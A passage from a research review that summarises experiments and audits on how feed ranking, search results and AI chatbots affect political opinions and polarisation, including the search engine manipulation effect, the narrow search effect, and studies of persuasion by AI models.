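| Liu and colleagues | Viewpoint of recommended videos | No consistent change | No reliable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostility of political posts | Not reported | About 2 degrees in either direction |
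| Stray and colleagues | Tone, viewpoint or both, depending on the ranker | Not tested | 0.03 SD lower |
| Gauthier and colleagues | The whole ranking | 0.12 SD to the right when switched on | No detectable change |

These results suggest that hostility affects how people feel about their opponents more than viewpoint does. Piccardi's experiment supports this most directly, because seeing more hostile posts from their own side made people colder towards the other side. But the viewpoint treatment was much weaker, since Liu's participants watched at most about half a video less from the other side. Add News also did as well as the ranker that targeted hostility, even though it did not target hostility itself.

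The null result for affective polarisation in Gauthier's experiment is compatible with the effects that Piccardi and Stray found. Milli and colleagues found that the hostile share of political posts was about a sixth lower in Twitter's chronological feed than in its algorithmic one. Piccardi's ranker removed nine-tenths of hostile posts and warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees. If the effect is proportional, cutting hostile posts by a sixth would warm feelings by about 0.4 degrees, or roughly 0.01 SD of the thermometer gap in Stray's sample. Gauthier's experiment could not reliably detect an effect that small, because its margin of error for switching the algorithm on was about 0.035 SD.

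Gauthier's result shows that a ranking can change opinions without detectably changing hostility. None of these experiments separated the effect of viewpoint from that of tone, which would require giving randomly assigned groups equal numbers of civil and hostile posts from each side and then measuring both opinions and feelings.

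## Experiments and audits on search results and AI answers

A search engine could drive opinions apart by giving people different results for the same query, or by giving narrow answers to the different queries they type. It could also slant its results the same way for everyone, which would shift opinion in one direction without dividing people.

### What Google shows to different people

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a browser extension to record the results pages that Americans saw during the 2018 and 2020 election campaigns. They also recorded which results people followed and which other sites they visited. Each news site had a score from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did). The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans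 and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the results Google showed | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| In the results people followed | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| In everything people visited | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed was about as large as the difference in score between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. It was inconsistent, and people's queries and demographics largely explained it. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's ranking, lead them to partisan news. The study, published in *Nature* in 2023, had final samples of 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

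The researchers scored whole sites rather than individual articles. If a Blue voter searches for "wind farm benefits" and a Red voter searches for "wind farm bird deaths", Google could send both to the same newspaper but to articles with opposite conclusions, and the two results would get the same score.

Earlier audits, which looked directly for personalisation, found some. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) reports that personalisation changed an average of 11.7 per cent of Google's results and 15.8 per cent of Bing's, with the largest effects on queries about politics, news and local businesses. But results can differ between users without being tailored to their political views.

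Matter, Hodler and Ladwig (2022), in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, tested whether Google shows liberal and conservative users different election results. They created 150 automated users in 25 American cities and gave them liberal, conservative or non-partisan browsing habits for over three months. Every day, all the users ran the same election searches on Google. On average, two users had about six of eight results in common. Google favoured sites that a user had visited before, but these were mostly popular, fairly centrist ones, so liberal and conservative users saw results with the same average slant.

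Location made more difference. Users in Democratic cities saw more liberal results than users in Republican cities, mainly because Google favoured local news sites. A conservative in a liberal city would therefore see somewhat more results from the other side. The automated users were not logged in to Google accounts, so the audit could have missed personalisation that depends on an account.

Other research is mixed. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) notes that some earlier audits found no significant personalisation by political profile, while more recent ones suggest that a user's leaning can affect the slant of results, especially in lists of top news stories. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) cites Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who found that people with different ideologies used different queries but received very similar results. They called this a "mainstreaming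 effect".

Search engines may make the audiences of news sites more politically mixed. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports that visitors who reached a news site through Google were more politically varied than those who reached it in other ways. This does not show that Google caused the difference, since people may search for different stories from those they read on a favourite site.

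### Results that favour one side for everyone

Search results may not be neutral even without a filter bubble. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used automated users to put neutral questions to four search engines before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. In the five European countries they studied, the results mentioned radical-right parties and politicians more than those of any other political family. For Google, polls, past election results and media coverage did not fully account for this pattern.

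In the United States, 83 per cent of the election issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. The other three search engines' results did not have this tilt. Leaving out the economy, which is important to most voters, reduced Google's figure to 62 per cent. The study counted mentions in headlines and web addresses, so a headline warning about the far right counted the same as one praising it.

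The psychologist Robert Epstein (not the Epstein who studied values on X) and Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments on whether slanted rankings change votes, reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine, and then answered again. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw those most favourable to candidate A first, and another saw those most favourable to candidate B first. In the experiments with two candidates, a control group saw the two kinds in alternation.

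The first three experiments had 306 American participants in total, and the fourth recruited more than 2,000 online. Participants in all four chose between two Australian politicians they knew little about. The fifth took place in India just before a real election, with 2,150 participants and three well-known candidates. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more, and by much more in some groups.

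The size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. Epstein and Robertson used "vote manipulation power":

VMP = (favoured candidate's votes after − votes before) / votes before

Vote manipulation power (VMP) is calculated by adding up the votes that each group with a biased ranking gave to the candidate its ranking favoured. *Watching the watchers*, by the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, works through the first experiment. A's votes rose from 8 to 22 in the group of 34 whose ranking favoured A, and B's rose from 23 to 24 in the group of 34 whose ranking favoured B. The total rose from 31 to 46, which gives a VMP of 48 per cent, although the net change was only 15 votes among 68 people, or 22 per cent.

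In an evenly split race between two candidates, VMP is a useful estimate of the change in the winning margin, but it overstates the share of people persuaded. Each switch adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other, so if 24 of 100 voters switch to the same candidate, that candidate's votes rise from 50 to 74 and the candidate wins by 48 points. The VMP is also 48 per cent, although only 24 per cent of voters switched.

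In India the VMP was 10.6 per cent. Zweig calculates that each ranking won its candidate an extra 2 to 4 per cent of all the voters who saw it. The researchers arrived at 20 per cent by leaving out people who had abandoned the favoured candidate after searching, reasoning that a search engine could identify such voters and show them something else. The figure of up to 80 per cent, which Epstein has often quoted, comes from one of many demographic subgroups. Zweig still considers a shift of 2 to 4 per cent important in a close election.

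These experiments also leave out most of what voters hear. Participants used a mock search engine for a few minutes and answered questions right afterwards, with no television, friends or rival campaign to contradict the results. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* adds that some voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates, and that Epstein and Robertson assumed the same effect on every undecided voter.

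Warnings reduce the effect. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) reported three further experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. The shift was 39.0 per cent without a warning, 22.1 per cent with an alert that the ranking was biased, and 13.8 per cent with a more detailed alert. Only alternating the results removed the shift completely.

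*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) extended the method to artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, with participants who had no strong views on these subjects. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, run in 2016, two groups began with almost the same average opinion. After they searched with opposite rankings, their averages were 1.8 points apart on an 11-point scale.

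A search engine could therefore increase issue polarisation if it gave Blue and Red voters opposite rankings. The audits found little evidence that Google does this.

### Position, mix and labels

A biased ranking could persuade people because they give more weight to whatever comes first, or because they read only the first few pages listed and so see mostly one side. Tim Draws and colleagues tested the first explanation in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They showed people with mild views on debated topics search results that were balanced overall, and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. Attitude change did not differ between rankings. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move towards the view expressed in most of the pages they had opened.

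If this is right, ranking matters mainly because it affects what people read. A company could then limit the effect by mixing viewpoints near the top of the page, where most people click. A balanced list of 30 results would help little if the first six all agreed.

*Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) describes an experiment with about 200 people who had strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Some saw a balanced page of ten results, and others saw a page slanted against their own view. Some participants also saw labels stating whether each result was for or against, with or without an explanation of the label. The labels led people to click on a more varied set of results, but the researchers found no systematic change in opinion.

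The slanted pages therefore neither noticeably moderated these participants' views nor made them more extreme, whereas slanted rankings shifted the views of undecided people in Epstein's experiments. People with strong views may be harder to sway, but the groups were also too small to detect a modest effect, with only about 34 people for each of the six combinations of page and label.

### The narrow search effect

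People can also get one-sided results from an impartial search engine by asking one-sided questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants. They argue that people phrase queries to fit their existing beliefs, and that search engines, which aim for relevance, return results that match the phrasing. For example, after the 2020 presidential election, people in states with a higher Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump won" rather than "Biden won".

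One experiment used a pair of queries about nuclear energy:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to search Google for either "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad".
2. Google returned results that matched the assigned wording.
3. Participants uploaded a screenshot of their results and rated their opinion of nuclear energy.

People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have held similar views on nuclear energy beforehand, but afterwards their opinions differed by 1.39 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the "good" group would rate nuclear energy more favourably than one from the "bad" group about 84 per cent of the time. Effects on five other topics ranged from 0.29 SD for future crime rates to 1.08 SD for the health effects of caffeine.

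Participants might have taken the assigned query as a hint about what to answer. To check this, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same page of results but told different groups that it came from different caffeine queries. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so the search results had caused the earlier difference.

The comparison between "good" and "bad" exaggerates what happens in ordinary use, because few people search in such one-sided terms. When participants wrote their own queries, independent raters judged that only 17 per cent of the queries on nuclear energy leaned either way. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their queries was 0.19 for nuclear energy and no higher than 0.24 for the other five assigned topics. Few people seemed to seek confirmation on purpose. In a study of food and drink, 8 per cent said they had written their query to support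 what they already believed.

In another experiment, 751 people reported their beliefs about caffeine, searched for information, and reported their beliefs again. Half used their own query, and the other half used a broad one, "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each point of difference in initial belief predicted 0.64 points of difference afterwards among people using their own query, and 0.55 points among those using the broad one. Two people who began 4 points apart would end about 2.6 points apart after their own searches and 2.2 after the broad search.

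Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing polarisation, because it measures whether people who disagree end up nearer to each other. Broad results brought them only slightly closer. The direction of people's own queries accounted for about 7 per cent of the link between earlier and later beliefs (0.045 of the 0.64 points), so most of the remaining disagreement did not come from how they had worded the search.

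People did not correct the problem well on their own. A second search made no detectable difference, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine the opposite query nearly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.7 to 0.9 points.

Changing the search results shifted beliefs without any effort from users. In one study, 770 people wrote their own queries about age and thinking ability. Some then saw results for their own query, while others saw a mixture of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mixture rated the effects of age 0.6 points more favourably and found the results just as useful and relevant. This shift in average belief in one direction shows that broader results changed people's minds, but it doesn't show that people who had disagreed came closer together.

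Leung and Urminsky mostly chose topics on which people can change their minds easily, and expect smaller effects where people have strong political loyalties. Broadening search results can also do harm when one side is wrong. Someone searching for accurate information about Barack Obama's birthplace would gain nothing from a page that gave conspiracy theories equal space.

### From results pages to AI answers

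Search engines now often answer questions directly, which could lead users to rely on a single summary. In 2022, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reported an early test with a mock search engine whose ranking favoured one candidate. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 48.7 per cent when a box above the results gave a biased answer and 44.1 per cent without the box, but the difference was not significant. People shown the box clicked on fewer results, an average of 3.4 compared with 4.3.

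Evidence on AI answers dates quickly because companies often replace their models. Leung and Urminsky repeated their experiment with answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but the two nuclear energy queries still left participants' opinions 0.50 SD apart. The gap was 1.39 SD with Google, though the researchers ran the two experiments separately.

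They also tried a version of Bing that used GPT-4. It turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching, which would remove the slant, but it did not do this consistently. The narrow search effect still appeared for caffeine. The researchers also instructed a ChatGPT-based chatbot to give balanced answers. These changed people's beliefs about age and thinking ability more than its ordinary answers did, and people found them just as useful.

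The 2024 election audit also covered ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Microsoft's Copilot, though with only 205 answers. Damião and colleagues found the chatbots more balanced than the search engines overall, but in Europe ChatGPT mentioned the radical right most often. The chatbots refused to answer some questions.

### Searching by conversation

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether a chatbot changes the questions people ask. They asked 115 Americans to research a short essay on one of three debated topics, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Each participant used a conventional search page, a chatbot built on a 2023 version of GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

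The researchers measured bias in the queries as the percentage that favoured the user's view minus the percentage that went against it. The difference was 1 percentage point for conventional search and 15 to 16 points for the two chatbots. Participants made only three or four queries each, so the gap between search and chatbots is about half a query per person. Participants wrote longer and more opinionated messages to the chatbots, perhaps because they treated them as conversation partners.

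Chatbot users' opinions did not move further towards their own side than those of people using conventional search. After the task, however, chatbot users showed a larger gap between how much they agreed with an article on their own side and how much they agreed with one on the other. Sharma and colleagues count this as opinion polarisation, but it measures reactions to articles, not views on the policy. As in the capital punishment experiments, people can judge opposing evidence harshly without becoming more extreme.

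In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot an opinion. The table compares people whose chatbot agreed with them, stayed neutral or disagreed. A positive attitude change means the person moved further towards their existing view on a six-point scale.

| Chatbot | Bias in queries | Attitude change | Bias in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 43% | +0.27 | 52% |
| Neutral | 16% | 0.00 | 35% |
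| Disagreed with the user | 12% | +0.08 | 16% |

A chatbot that agreed with people led them to ask far more one-sided questions. It may also have made their opinions slightly more extreme, but the difference from the neutral chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned participants between it and the other two groups.

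The chatbot that disagreed had no clear effect on opinions in either direction. People who used it seemed to write more balanced essays, so they had probably taken in some of the opposing arguments without adopting them. Each group had only about 75 people, and most of them talked to the chatbot about each question for no more than a few minutes.

### When a model argues back

Researchers have found much larger changes when they use a model to persuade people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had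 not faded two months later.

The model could respond to each person's own reasons, which an article written for everyone cannot do. But it argued only against factual beliefs, most of them false, so the results do not show what happens when the disagreement is about values.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI models persuade people on political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, about one of 707 issues. Conversation persuaded people 40 to 50 per cent more than a written message from the same model. In a follow-up a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained.

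The set-up that the researchers optimised for persuasion shifted people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate, so people whose opinions changed a lot were not necessarily better informed.

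In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 US presidential election. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

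All three projects are evidence against the idea that opposing arguments usually backfire, at least when a model presents them politely and people have agreed to the conversation. As with articles, whether these conversations bring the two sides closer depends on who hears which arguments. If all likely Trump voters used the pro-Harris model and all likely Harris voters used the pro-Trump one, the average gap between them would shrink by about 5.4 points. The gap could grow if people chose a model whose arguments matched their existing views.

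These experiments, like most on reading arguments, provide little evidence about affective polarisation because they measured beliefs, policy opinions and support for candidates. People who ask an assistant for information also have not agreed to a debate. In the experiment closest to that situation, Sharma and colleagues found no clear change in opinion when the chatbot disagreed with its user.
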